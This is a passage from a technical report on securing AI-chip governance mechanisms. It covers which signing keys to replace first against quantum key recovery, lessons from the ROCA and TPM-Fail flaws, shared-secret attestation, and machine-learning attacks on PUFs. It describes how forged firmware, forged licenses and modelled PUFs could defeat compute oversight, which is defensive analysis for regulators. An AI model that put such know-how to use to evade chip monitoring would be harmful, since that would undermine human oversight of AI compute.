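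Much of this disagreement arises because Ansari mostly rates whether a mechanism is ready to use, while Baker and colleagues ask whether it would catch a state determined to hide a violation. An electricity meter, for example, can be ready to use and still fail to catch such a state.

Harack and colleagues' view is closer to that of Baker and colleagues. They find that outside monitoring can help check a country's declarations but can't verify compliance with rules about what its data centers compute. They think such compliance can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their plan depends on cryptographic commitments, inspected hardware, and a neutral data center for running the checks. They expect that the cryptography can be adapted to a world with quantum computers.

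The two groups differ more over evidence from people, which also needs no cryptography. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work are three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose, and the group thinks each of the six could in principle verify compliance on its own. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, any of whom might have reported a violation, though automation may shrink such teams. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could rest on this evidence alone, because a government could staff a secret project with loyal people and keep them away from interviewers. Still, an employee may be able to tell a regulator what a site was computing, which meters and satellites cannot show.

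## Which keys to protect first

A large governance regime could depend on millions of RSA and elliptic-curve keys, which nobody can replace all at once. The order of replacement matters most if key recovery is slow at first. Cloudflare (2026) expects the first quantum computers that can recover keys to be scarce and expensive, and expects attackers to use them on long-lived keys such as root certificates and code-signing keys. Attackers would face similar choices if they had a mathematical attack that was expensive to run on ordinary computers.

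### One root key or a million chip keys

Suppose an adversary has one machine that recovers one key a day. If the adversary starts with the key that signs a manufacturer's firmware, it can sign altered firmware for a million chips the next day. Recovering those chips' individual identity keys would take about 2,700 years. Over a chip's five-year working life, the machine would recover about 1,800 identity keys, less than 2% of those in a 100,000-chip cluster.

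Faster recovery or more machines would mainly increase the danger to chip keys:

| Time per key | Machines | One root key | 10,000 chip keys | A million chip keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 | 10 days | 270 years | 27,000 years |
| 1 day | 1 | 1 day | 27 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 day | 100 | 1 day | 100 days | 27 years |
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 hour | 14 months | 114 years |
| 18 minutes | 1 | 18 minutes | 4 months | 34 years |
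| 18 minutes | 100 | 18 minutes | 30 hours | 4 months |

The 18-minute figure is the faster of two estimates by Babbush and colleagues for a 256-bit curve, on a machine with just under 500,000 qubits.

The table assumes that each machine works on a separate key, but several machines could work on the same one. Babbush and colleagues cite a calculation in which 11 machines, each with the preparatory half of the work already done, break a key about 6.5 times faster than one. This speedup hardly matters for a root key that stays in use for years, but it could matter for a key that its owner replaces every day.

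Recovering keys on the same curve in batches can also take less computation per key. In an earlier design that Babbush and colleagues discuss, batching cut the number of the most demanding operations from about 200 million per key to 50 million. A similar reduction would shorten the 2,700 years to about 700.

Using a separate license key for each batch of 10,000 chips would raise the time needed to forge licenses for a million chips from one day to 100 days. But a company whose 10,000 chips all came from one batch would still need to break only one key.

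### Why elliptic-curve keys may fall before RSA keys

*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi et al., 2026) estimates that a quantum computer with about 30,000 qubits of a specialized superconducting type could recover a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in an hour, and that one with about 23,000 could recover an RSA-2048 key in about three days. For slower machines built from atoms, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu et al., 2026) estimates 10 days with 26,000 qubits for the elliptic-curve key, and 97 days with 102,000 qubits for the RSA-2048 key. Current quantum computers have at most a few thousand qubits, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak et al., 2026).

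Nvidia's chip identity keys almost certainly use P-384, which has 384-bit keys. Since the work grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, recovering one would take about 3.4 times as long as recovering a 256-bit key. That would be three or four hours on the machine Pappalardo and colleagues describe, still far less than for an RSA-2048 key.

P-384 might need a larger machine than RSA-2048, though. The circuits from Babbush and colleagues use about 4.5 error-corrected qubits per bit of the key, or roughly 1,700 for P-384, while Żarski and colleagues list about 1,400 for RSA-2048.

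Longer RSA keys allow some extra time to upgrade. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded. By the same cube rule, the machine in the first estimate would take about 11 days to recover a key of that length. None of this applies to a mathematical shortcut, which could weaken RSA first.

### Scoring the keys

The table below scores five kinds of key, with higher scores for more urgent cases. Each key gets 1 to 4 points for what it unlocks and 1 to 3 for each of the other criteria. For the algorithm, a 256-bit curve gets 3, P-384 or RSA-2048 gets 2, and longer RSA gets 1. Where a design doesn't specify the algorithm, the score is based on a likely choice.

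The priority is the first score multiplied by the sum of the other four, because recovering a key that unlocks little is a poor use of a scarce machine, even if it is easy. The scores are rough judgments, so small differences between them mean little.

| Key | What it unlocks | Public key exposed | Weakness of algorithm | Hard to replace | Hard to notice misuse | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
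| Firmware-signing root | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 40 |
| License authorizer's key | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Device-certificate root | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Timestamp and log keys | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| One chip's identity key | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |

The firmware-signing root key is the first to protect because forged firmware can disable a chip's meter, license check and connection limits all at once. The key may also be impossible to replace, since the processor that starts the firmware checks on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs boots from unchangeable memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

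While key recovery is slow, a regulator might still notice forged firmware. The adversary would have the firmware key but not the chips' identity keys, so genuine attestation reports could reveal the forged firmware's fingerprint. But if the adversary took a second day to recover the key that signs the manufacturer's list of approved firmware, it could run altered firmware on every chip and still pass remote checks.

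The license authorizer's key scores almost as high. Chips don't report which license they accepted, and in Petrie's proposed off-switch design, the public key is part of the circuit. The score assumes a 256-bit curve, the likely choice for a small circuit.

Breaking the device-certificate root key would affect as many chips, but this key is easier to defend. Verifiers can replace it on their own servers, and they can detect most forged certificates for nonexistent chips by checking the manufacturer's register.

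Log keys are easy to replace too, and a verifier who has stored earlier roots can detect a rewritten history. A forged timestamp is harder to catch because it may not contradict any other record.

Chip identity keys rank last only because recovering them one by one is slow. If an adversary could recover the keys of a whole cluster within weeks, the first score for chip keys would rise from 1 to 3 and their priority from 11 to 33, which would put them well above the device-certificate root.

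### Why a hash in the fuses hides little

All five kinds of key get the same score for exposure, including firmware keys that a chip stores only as a hash. Chip designers often store the hash to save space in the fuses, since a SHA-384 hash takes 48 bytes and a 3,072-bit RSA key takes 384. Each firmware image then includes the full public key. The chip hashes that key, compares the result with the hash in its fuses, and uses the key to check the signature if they match. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's firmware images also include their public keys.

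The hash hides the public key only until the manufacturer releases the first firmware image. After that, anyone with the image can start to recover the private key. Many Bitcoin addresses also hide a public key behind a hash until the owner makes a payment. A thief then has about 10 minutes to recover the private key before the network records the payment, whereas a firmware key stays useful for years.

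Leaving the public key out of the image wouldn't help if the signature used ECDSA, because anyone can compute a short list of possible public keys from a signature and the signed message.

Hashes do protect spare keys that the manufacturer has never used or revealed. If the manufacturer switched to a spare after a break, the adversary would need another day to recover that key. But switching helps only if the chip also stops accepting the old key. According to Nvidia documentation that Petrie quotes, the H100 supports key revocation. The owner could still refuse the update that revokes the old key.

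### Would an adversary use its machine on governance keys?

A thief would probably target cryptocurrency first. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins in an old type of account whose public keys are already visible. One forged signature can empty an account, and no bank can reverse the transfer. A million AI chips at $30,000 each are worth $30 billion, but a forger gains only the use of chips that it or its customers hold.

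A government might prefer to read military or diplomatic messages it has recorded. Decrypting them could take a slow machine years, because each conversation may have its own key agreement.

These rival targets don't protect a root key for long, because the machine can recover each key quickly. It would recover the fiftieth key on the list within two months at one key a day, or in about 16 months at 10 days per key.

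Bribing someone with access to a signing key might also cost less than recovering the key with a quantum computer. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* quotes Sharon Goldberg, a Cloudflare product director, who expects attackers with scarce, expensive quantum computers to look for the easiest target.

A government might also avoid forging signatures to keep its break secret. Cloudflare suggests that the owner of a fast machine might only decrypt recorded traffic, since forgeries could reveal what the machine can do. Sophie Schmieg of Google compares this to the breaking of Germany's Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

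But some forgeries carry little risk of discovery. An owner who loads forged firmware or licenses onto chips in its own secret data center doesn't have to show them to anyone. A forged device certificate or log is useful only when the adversary presents it to a verifier, who may notice a contradiction. An adversary who wants to avoid discovery therefore has even more reason to prefer the two highest-ranked keys.

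An adversary could also use a recovered key sparingly. A company might run altered firmware on only a few hundred chips, or underreport its hours by 10%, which power records might not expose. The absence of known forgeries would therefore be weak evidence that the keys were still safe.

### An order of replacement

Adding a post-quantum key protects a chip only if the chip stops accepting the old key. If it accepts either an ECDSA or a post-quantum signature, an attacker who can forge ECDSA signatures can still pass the check. Each step below therefore includes removing the old key.

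1. **The firmware-signing root.** Most repairs to deployed chips arrive as firmware, so they are only as secure as the firmware check. New chips need a post-quantum check in their read-only startup code. This work should start immediately because new hardware is slow to arrive. For example, Petrie's 2024 paper allowed two to four years for licensing built into hardware. Cloudflare reports that a senior IBM executive can't rule out quantum attacks on high-value targets as early as 2029. The manufacturer should replace the key for its list of approved firmware at the same time, since that list could reveal forged firmware on older chips.
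2. **The license authorizer's key.** One recovered key could unlock every chip that trusts it, including smuggled chips that no inspector can find. If the key is part of the circuit, the designer must replace it before manufacture. If it is in firmware, an update can replace it once the firmware check is secure.
3. **The device-certificate root and the keys directly below it.** These protect against any number of invented chips, but verifiers can change them without new hardware, so this step may finish before the first two. It should include the service that reports revoked certificates. Aumasson, a cryptographer, lists such reports among the things that fail when RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography break.
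4. **Timestamp and log keys.** New keys need only a software change, and stored copies of old roots already provide some protection. If a regulator relies on timestamps to settle disputes, it should move them up the list, because new keys do nothing for old timestamps.
5. **Individual chip keys.** They come last because there are so many, each affects only one chip, and keys in fuses can't be changed. Manufacturers can give new chips post-quantum keys and leave the old ones until owners retire the hardware. Chip keys should move up to third place once an adversary could recover a whole cluster's keys within a year. For 100,000 chips at an hour per key, that would take about a dozen machines.

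## What earlier failures of hardware keys showed

Manufacturers and governments have several times had to deal with hardware keys they could no longer trust, though nobody has yet had to recover from a general break of RSA or elliptic curves. The closest precedent is ROCA, a flaw made public in 2017 that let outsiders compute private keys from public ones.

### ROCA: weak keys from a trusted chip

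An RSA key starts with two secret prime numbers. Finding large primes is slow on a smartcard, so Infineon, one of the three largest makers of security chips, used a shortcut in its software library. Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017) that the shortcut gave all the primes a common structure. For a 512-bit key, this structure left only about 2^99 possible primes instead of 2^256, and it also made searching them easier.

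Nemec and colleagues found the flaw without seeing the library's code, by noticing odd statistical patterns in a large set of keys they had exported from smartcards. The library had been in use since at least 2012, in products with high-level security certificates, so the flaw went unnoticed for about five years. They partly blame the secrecy of the code for the delay.

The processor times below are worst cases for a single core, and average times are about half as long. The costs come from Nemec and colleagues' disclosure page, *ROCA* (2017).

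| RSA key length | Processor time | Cost | Keys tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2 hours | $0.06 | Chosen at random |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $40 to $80 | Chosen at random |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $20,000 to $40,000 | The 24 easiest of 137,000 |
| 3,072 bits | About 10^25 years | Infeasible | None |
| 4,096 bits | 1.3 billion years | Infeasible | None |

A thousand cores could recover any 2,048-bit key from the library within about two months. The 4,096-bit keys were weaker than the 3,072-bit ones because the amount of structure in a key depended on its length.

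Infineon learned of the flaw at the start of February 2017, and the researchers waited until October 16 to warn the public. By then Microsoft, Google, HP and Lenovo had released updates. Some products could not be fixed, because the library was often in read-only memory. The endorsement key in a trusted platform module (TPM), which plays the same role as an AI chip's device identity key, is permanent. Anyone who recovered one could make a key created on an ordinary computer look as if it belonged to the TPM. Ten of the 41 laptop models the researchers tested had TPMs that produced weak keys, and the researchers thought organizations would have to replace such laptops.

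### Estonia's identity cards

ROCA affected at least a billion chips worldwide, according to *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA). About 800,000 of the chips were in Estonian identity cards, which people used to log in to some 5,000 public and private services and to sign legal documents.

Estonia heard about the flaw from the researchers on August 30, almost seven months after Infineon did. RIA says the usual warnings from vendors and international bodies failed.

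*Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, an Estonian company that worked on the repair, explains how the engineers chose a fix. Cybernetica estimated that replacing the cards would take at least a year. The engineers couldn't switch to longer RSA keys, because the chip couldn't generate 3,072-bit ones. The government couldn't load keys made elsewhere, because a card had to generate its own keys for its signatures to be legally binding. The chip also supported elliptic curves, which the flaw didn't affect, so the engineers moved the cards to P-384.

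The update was ready on October 25, eight weeks after the warning. Estonia already had a system for updating cards over the internet, but it wasn't built for so many at once and had technical problems when the main effort began on October 31. On November 3 the police suspended the certificates of the 760,000 cards still at risk. According to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), people had updated about 330,000 cards by early December, some of them at temporary service points in shopping centers.

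By late March 2018, people had renewed 471,000 ID cards, 339,000 of them remotely and 132,000 in person (RIA, *ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night*, 2018). Owners of 18,000 older cards had to renew in person because those cards couldn't use the online system (ERR News, *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely*). On April 1 the government permanently revoked the certificates of the nearly 300,000 remaining cards. Few of their owners had used them electronically. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reported that owners had renewed 95% of the cards in electronic use, and that RIA knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw.

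The cost of an attack may have helped. Recovering one key would have cost about $20,000 on average, so a foreign government could have cheaply impersonated one minister, but recovering the keys of all 760,000 cards would have cost about $15 billion.

### TPM-Fail: keys exposed by timing

Unlike the weak keys in ROCA, the keys in TPM-Fail were sound, but the devices leaked them through timing. Each elliptic-curve signature uses a fresh secret number, and some TPMs signed slightly faster when that number was small. An attacker who timed enough signatures could work out the private key.

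Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019), in *TPM-FAIL*, found the leak by timing TPMs in ordinary computers, without access to the TPMs' code. It affected Intel's firmware TPM and a separate STMicroelectronics chip, which had a security certificate that explicitly covered timing attacks.

With administrator access, Moghimi and colleagues took under four minutes (the paper's abstract says under two) to collect enough signatures from Intel's TPM to recover a key. An ordinary user needed about 18 minutes. The STMicroelectronics chip took about 80 minutes with administrator access. They also recovered a key over a network from a server that used Intel's TPM to identify itself. The Register reported that this took around five hours.

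Intel learned of the flaw on February 1, 2019, traced it to an outdated version of its own cryptographic library, and released a firmware update on November 12, more than nine months later. STMicroelectronics learned of the flaw in May, and by September the researchers had confirmed that a revised chip resisted the attack. Neither fix could make an exposed key secret again, so owners also had to generate new keys, as Vulners advised.

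Physical access can expose keys too. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers obtained attestation keys from fully updated server processors in 2025 and used them to make unprotected AI workloads pass as confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs. AMD said that such physical attacks were out of scope and that it planned no fix, and Intel took a similar position, according to Particle News. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replied that these protections are supposed to withstand physical access. A protection that excludes physical attacks is of little use in chip governance, because the adversary usually owns the building that houses the chips.

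### Why a general break would be harder to repair

| | ROCA | TPM-Fail | General public-key break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys at risk | RSA keys from one company's library | Elliptic-curve keys in two companies' TPMs | RSA and elliptic-curve keys from every company |
| What the attacker needs | The public key | More than a thousand timed signatures | The public key |
| Safe replacement | Elliptic curves, or RSA keys made elsewhere | New keys after a firmware fix | Post-quantum keys, if the device supports them |
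| Signed updates and revocations | Still reliable | Still reliable | Forgeable |

Estonia's engineers could switch to P-384 because only RSA keys from one library were weak. Nvidia's chips very likely use P-384 already, so the same switch would not protect them from a break in elliptic-curve cryptography.

Estonia also still had trustworthy authorities to certify the new keys. Nemec and colleagues found no weak keys in 173 root certificates that browsers or operating systems trusted, or in 1,869 certificates issued directly or indirectly under such roots. After a general break of public-key cryptography, an adversary could forge the new certificates as easily as the old ones.

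Revocation also depends on signatures that can't be forged. When Intel fixes a flaw in its confidential-computing firmware, it may follow the update with a "TCB recovery", which changes the attestation results so that a verifier can tell which machines still need the fix. A chip owner who could forge the signature on those results could make an unpatched machine look patched.

Defenders could also tell which keys ROCA had weakened. A test of the public key took microseconds and produced no false alarms in a million sound keys. If RSA or elliptic curves fail in general, every key is suspect, so no test can pick out the weak ones.

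### Are ordinary flaws the nearer danger?

A regulator with a limited budget might reasonably fix ordinary flaws before preparing for quantum computers, because ordinary flaws keep appearing and nobody has publicly recovered a full-size key with a quantum computer. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, described a separate manufacturing error that exposed one cardholder's private key. In August 2026, nearly seven years after TPM-Fail, Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed another timing leak. The leak was in the group's own reference code, which manufacturers use to build TPMs, and it affected every revision up to 2025.

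Ordinary flaws could also do more damage to AI chips than to identity cards or laptops, because so many AI chips come from one company. If Nvidia's factory had generated its chips' identity keys with a flaw like ROCA, attestation would fail for most of the world's advanced AI chips, and nobody could replace the keys, because they are stored in fuses that can't be rewritten. Nvidia's firmware signatures would still work, but a general break in public-key cryptography might defeat those too.

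But a general break may not require a quantum computer. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre declined to say whether the newly discovered threat involves one. Given the US agencies' reassurance, ordinary flaws are probably still the more likely problem this year, but it would be risky to assume that this will hold for the life of a chip sold today.

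The two problems also leave different amounts of time for repair. Estonia needed eight weeks to prepare an update and Intel needed nine months, but both could start after they learned of the flaw. A manufacturer that waits for a general break before adding a post-quantum firmware check will be too late to protect the chips it has already sold.

Post-quantum signatures are designed to resist quantum computers, but their keys can leak through timing or physical attacks just as elliptic-curve keys can, and new code often has new bugs. During the changeover, a chip could therefore require both an elliptic-curve and a post-quantum signature on each firmware update, though losing either signing key would then block all updates.

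A regulator should probably prioritize physical security for chips already in use and post-quantum checks for chips still being designed. Most preparations for recovery are useful in either case.

### A recovery checklist

1. **Make an inventory.** For each chip model, record the algorithm behind every key, the firmware version, where the key is stored and whether anyone can replace it. It also helps to record how the server was set up. In *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025), Intel attributed one case of physical key extraction partly to a computer maker that had skipped a recommended final step in manufacturing. A regulator should require chip makers to report suspected key flaws within days, so that it doesn't have to rely on outside researchers as Estonia did.

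2. **Install a second, independent root before sale.** This is a spare public key that a chip uses only to retire its main root key and accept a replacement. It should use different mathematics and different code, and hash-based signatures are a natural choice. Estonia had a fallback only because its card makers had included several cryptographic libraries, and RIA says the damage would otherwise have been much worse.

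3. **Plan and rehearse re-enrollment.** Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026) describes how a TPM with a suspect RSA key can use it one last time to vouch for a new elliptic-curve key. The group calls this a "leap of faith", because an attacker might already be exploiting the flaw, and suggests doing it in a trusted environment where possible. A move to post-quantum keys would work similarly, but after a break inspectors would have to do it on site. At 15 minutes per eight-chip server, re-enrolling a million chips would keep 15 inspectors busy for a year. The plan should also set a date after which the old keys no longer count, because chip owners may lack the motive that Estonians had to renew their cards, which was to keep using online services.

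4. **Write rules for the period of doubt.** There may be months when a regulator has good reason to distrust a key but no proof that anyone has broken it. Estonia had a rule for proof: Vaba Eesti Sõna reported that a single confirmed case of a cracked card would have obliged the police to void all of the roughly 750,000 at risk. That trigger would be too slow for chip governance, because a careful forger leaves no confirmed case. A regulator could instead act when a named agency warns about an algorithm, or when the estimated cost of recovering a key falls below a set amount. The rules should state who makes that decision, which evidence replaces signed reports in the meantime, and whether chips keep running if their licenses are in doubt. They should also allow suspension, which Estonia could lift card by card as people renewed, while other countries revoked their certificates outright.

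## Replacing signatures with shared secrets

A chip that identifies itself with a shared secret has no public key from which an adversary could compute the private one. It needs only a message authentication code (MAC) and a key that the regulator also holds:

1. The factory generates a random 256-bit key, writes it into chip 4417's fuses, and records it next to the chip's serial number.
2. The manufacturer delivers its list of keys to the regulator.
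3. To check the chip, the regulator sends it a nonce.
4. The chip computes a MAC over the nonce and its report, such as 700 hours of use, and returns the report with the MAC.
5. The regulator looks up the chip's key, computes the same MAC and compares the two.

Someone who recorded all of these checks would still have to guess the 256-bit key. The MACs can be shorter than the key, and Das and colleagues recommend 16 bytes. If a forger submitted one guess for every genuine report from 10,000 devices, each reporting once a second for 20 years, the chance of success would be about 3 in 10 million with 8-byte MACs and about 2 in 10^26 with 16-byte ones.

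### SIM cards

Mobile phone networks have identified their customers with shared secrets for decades. Under 3GPP's *TS 33.102* (2022), a security standard for mobile networks, only the SIM and the customer's home network hold the SIM's permanent key. That key is 128 or 256 bits long, according to iTecSpec's *Security features*.

When the customer travels, the foreign network doesn't have the SIM's key, so it requests a batch of "authentication vectors" from the home network to check the SIM. Each contains a random challenge, the correct answer, some temporary keys, and a token showing that the challenge came from the home network. The SIM checks the token and its sequence number before it answers. The foreign network can use each vector for only one check.

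A regulator could similarly keep all the chip keys in one well-guarded place and give vectors to inspectors or to the landmarks that time a chip's replies. A thief who broke into a landmark would get only its unused vectors. A precomputed answer can show that a chip is present, but it can't authenticate a meter reading that nobody knows in advance. To authenticate a reading, the chip could tag its report with one of the temporary keys, which the inspector also has.

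### The key database

*Mind the SIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2025, malware on a server at SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, exposed SIM authentication keys and about 27 million subscriber identifiers. U.S. Forces Korea warned that criminals could use the data to clone SIMs and intercept login codes. The country's privacy regulator counted 23.2 million affected users and fined the company a record 134.8 billion won. Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion KRW* (2025) reports that the hacker first entered the network in August 2021. SK Telecom noticed unauthorized access to the server in February 2022 but didn't check the server for malware.

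SK Telecom's main remedy was to offer every customer a new SIM. Nine of the 17 customers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had replaced theirs. A key in an AI chip's fuses is harder to replace than a SIM.

The regulator's database would be just as attractive to thieves. A million 256-bit keys take up only 32 megabytes, and whoever copied them could impersonate every chip. A regulator who checks signatures needs only public keys, which are useless to a thief until public-key cryptography breaks. Instead of storing every shared key, the regulator could compute each one from the chip's serial number and a single master secret. That secret would be easier to guard, but a thief who stole its 32 bytes could compute the key of any chip whose serial number they knew.

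The keys must also reach the regulator safely. If the manufacturer sends the list of keys over a connection that relies on elliptic-curve key agreement, anyone who records the traffic can read every key once that cryptography is broken. The mechanism would then fail outright, even though its daily checks used only MACs. Sending the list by courier on an encrypted drive would avoid this, provided the drive's key traveled separately and didn't depend on breakable cryptography.

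Chips already in use are harder to enroll. Nvidia says it destroyed its copies of the H100's private identity keys, so it can't turn them into shared secrets. If firmware can give a chip an ML-KEM key pair, the regulator could use the public key to send the chip a secret that only the matching private key can recover. Das and colleagues set up their devices this way. As with a new attestation key, someone must first confirm that the ML-KEM key belongs to the right chip. After a break, this may require an inspector's visit. The chip must also verify that the secret came from the regulator, since anyone with the ML-KEM public key could send one. Das and colleagues have the sender sign with ML-DSA.

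### Why a MAC is not transferable proof

Suppose country A monitors country B's chips under a treaty. A produces a report with a valid MAC showing that chip 4417 ran for 700 hours, and accuses B of a violation. B replies that the chip ran for 300 hours and that A invented the report. A has the key, so it could have forged the report. Other countries can't tell who is lying. They can't check the MAC unless A gives them the key, and then they could forge reports too.

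The same problem lets a guilty country deny a genuine report. It matters less to a domestic regulator that can inspect after a suspicious report, because the regulator only has to convince itself that the inspection is worthwhile.

One remedy is to give each party its own key. If nine governments monitor a chip, the chip can hold nine keys and attach nine 16-byte MACs, or 144 bytes, to each report. Each government can check its own MAC but can't forge the other eight. If every government except B confirms that its MAC matches the 700-hour report, B has to argue that the other eight conspired against it. An outsider still has to trust what the governments say they found. Each government should load its own key during enrollment, because a factory that loaded all nine could forge any report.

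Split custody protects against a single thief or corrupt official. A regulator could have two agencies hold separate keys for each chip and accept a report only if both find a valid MAC. It could also split one key into two halves that reveal nothing separately, but it would have to combine them to check each MAC, which should happen only inside a hardware security module. Neither arrangement gives an outsider proof, since the two agencies could forge a report together.

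### Delayed key release

TESLA, a protocol for authenticating broadcasts, makes MACs more useful as evidence by having the sender reveal each key after it is too late to use it in a forgery. Galileo's satellites do the same with their navigation messages. Applied to an AI chip, it could work like this:

1. The chip picks a random seed and hashes it 43,800 times, once for each hour in five years. Each result along the way is a key. The chip gives the final result, called the anchor, to every government during enrollment.
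2. The chip uses the keys in reverse order. In the first hour it tags its report with the key that hashes to the anchor, in the second hour with the key that hashes to the first hour's key, and so on.
3. The governments all record the report and its MAC.
4. The chip reveals that hour's key. Anyone can hash it back to the anchor to confirm that it belongs to the chip, then check the MAC.

The governments can't work out the next key, because they would have to reverse the hash function. Nobody can use a revealed key to forge a report that everyone has already recorded.

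TESLA normally reveals keys on a schedule, so the sender and receivers need synchronized clocks. Das and colleagues instead have each device reveal its key only after a signed log checkpoint has fixed its report. The device also adds an ordinary MAC that the log's operator can check immediately. The device must not derive its seed from the secret it shares with the operator, or the operator could compute every future key. The extra work takes the device about 5.5 microseconds per report and an auditor about 3.

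With delayed release, governments need reliable evidence of when they recorded each report, because a report first received after its key is public could be forged. Das and colleagues use signed checkpoints as this evidence. A chip that restarts from an old saved state might also reuse a key it has already revealed. In 150 tests that restored old states, a version without a protected counter reused 19,200 report numbers, while one with a counter in a trusted platform module detected the problem every time.

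### Keys from manufacturing variations

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on manufacturing variations unique to each chip. Some products use a PUF to regenerate a key whenever the chip powers on. The circuit produces nearly the same pattern of bits each time, error correction removes the differences, and the chip turns the corrected pattern into the key. An attacker who opens a switched-off chip won't find the key in its fuses.

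This changes where the key comes from but not what it can do. If the chip uses it as an elliptic-curve private key, an adversary can still compute it from the public key once public-key cryptography breaks. If the chip uses it for MACs, the regulator still needs a copy of the key.

Other PUFs answer challenges directly, without a key. Before the chip leaves the factory, the regulator records its answers to some random challenges, and later uses each challenge only once. Such a PUF may have 2^64 possible challenges, far too many for the owner to record. Because it uses no cryptography, it also seems immune to any cryptographic advance.

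The best-known design is the arbiter PUF, in which two electrical signals race through a series of stages, often 64. Each bit of the challenge determines whether the signals swap paths at one stage, and the answer shows which signal finishes first. Tiny differences between the paths decide the race. The answer is the sign of

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄

where the w's are the chip's fixed delay differences and the x's are +1 or −1, which anyone can work out from the challenge. To predict the chip's answers, an adversary only has to estimate 64 numbers. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, give a toy example with three stages in which knowing three answers lets an adversary predict a fourth more than 70% of the time.

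### Machine learning against PUFs

Designers have tried to make the answers harder to learn by combining several of them into one, usually with XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (Becker, 2015) tested commercial radio tags that combined four answers and were promoted by their maker for uses such as detecting counterfeit drugs. Collecting 1,024 answers from a tag took less than 0.2 seconds, and training a model took about 40 seconds on a laptop. The model was right 85.8% of the time, which was enough to impersonate a tag because electrical noise made the tags themselves only 87.5% consistent. The attack worked on all ten tags, and a programmable card costing less than $25 passed as a genuine tag.

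Becker then used the noise to attack larger designs. If a PUF gives different answers to the same challenge, one of its races was probably nearly tied. This lets an attacker model the component PUFs one at a time, so the number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of components. Researchers had thought it grew exponentially.

The table's first three rows are from Becker's experiments. The fourth is from *Going Deep* (2020), which attacked PUFs built from rings of logic gates, and the last is from *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023).

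| Design | Answers used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial tags, 4 answers combined | 1,024 | 85.8% |
| 8 arbiter PUFs combined, simulated | 300,000 | 95.3% |
| 32 arbiter PUFs combined, simulated | 2 million | 83.6% |
| 4 bistable ring PUFs combined | 20,000 to 50,000 | Over 95% |
| 9 arbiter PUFs combined, on a programmable chip | 75,000 | About 96% for each component |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because if the nine models make independent errors, their combined prediction is right only about 75% of the time. A verifier that asked for enough answers could probably distinguish the models from a real chip, unless the chip was also very noisy.

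*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) argues that accuracy alone can mislead, because an attacker may need far more answers from one PUF than from another to predict both equally well. *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* reports breaking several designs with a tenth as many answers as earlier attacks needed.

*Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) presents a new PUF design whose answers three standard machine-learning methods could predict only 50% to 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But its challenges are only 32 bits long, so an owner who could query it a million times a second would record the answer to every possible challenge in 72 minutes. The table would fit in 17 gigabytes.

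Earlier claims of resistance have proved wrong. Fei and colleagues note that researchers broke the 2018 Interpose PUF in 2020 and a 2020 design in 2024. They propose calculating how much any set of known answers reveals, instead of waiting for someone to invent a better attack. Their method assumes that the adversary has no physical access to the PUF, which is unrealistic for a chip in its owner's data center.

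Even a PUF that nobody could model wouldn't provide transferable proof, because the verifier already knows the answers it will accept.

### Petrie's blocks without public keys

Petrie sketches two kinds of off-switch block that use shared secrets, as a backup to blocks that check signatures. In one, each block stores its own 256-bit key in antifuses and generates a random nonce. The authorizer encrypts the nonce with AES-256 and returns the result as a license. The block can check the license because it has the same key.

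A public-key break doesn't help an adversary forge these licenses if the factory delivered the keys safely. But unlike the signature-checking blocks, this block contains a secret that someone might extract. Petrie recommends giving each block a different key, so that scanning one block doesn't unlock the others. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the authorizer would have to store 320 kilobytes of keys for each chip, or 320 gigabytes for a million chips.

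The other kind of block uses no cryptography. The factory fills it with 10,000 random bits and gives the authorizer a copy. To request a license, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the license consists of the bits at those positions. Petrie expects a block to need about 100 licenses over five years. An owner who saved them all would learn at most 5,000 bits, half the secret.

A PUF could supply the bits instead, as Petrie notes, but an arbiter PUF would be a poor choice. A hundred licenses would reveal up to 5,000 of its responses, and Becker needed only 1,024 to model the commercial tags.

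### How long guessing would take

Petrie estimates that an attacker who knows half the bits would have to guess the other 25 in each license. That takes about 2^25 attempts, or about a year if the block enforces a delay of one second per attempt.

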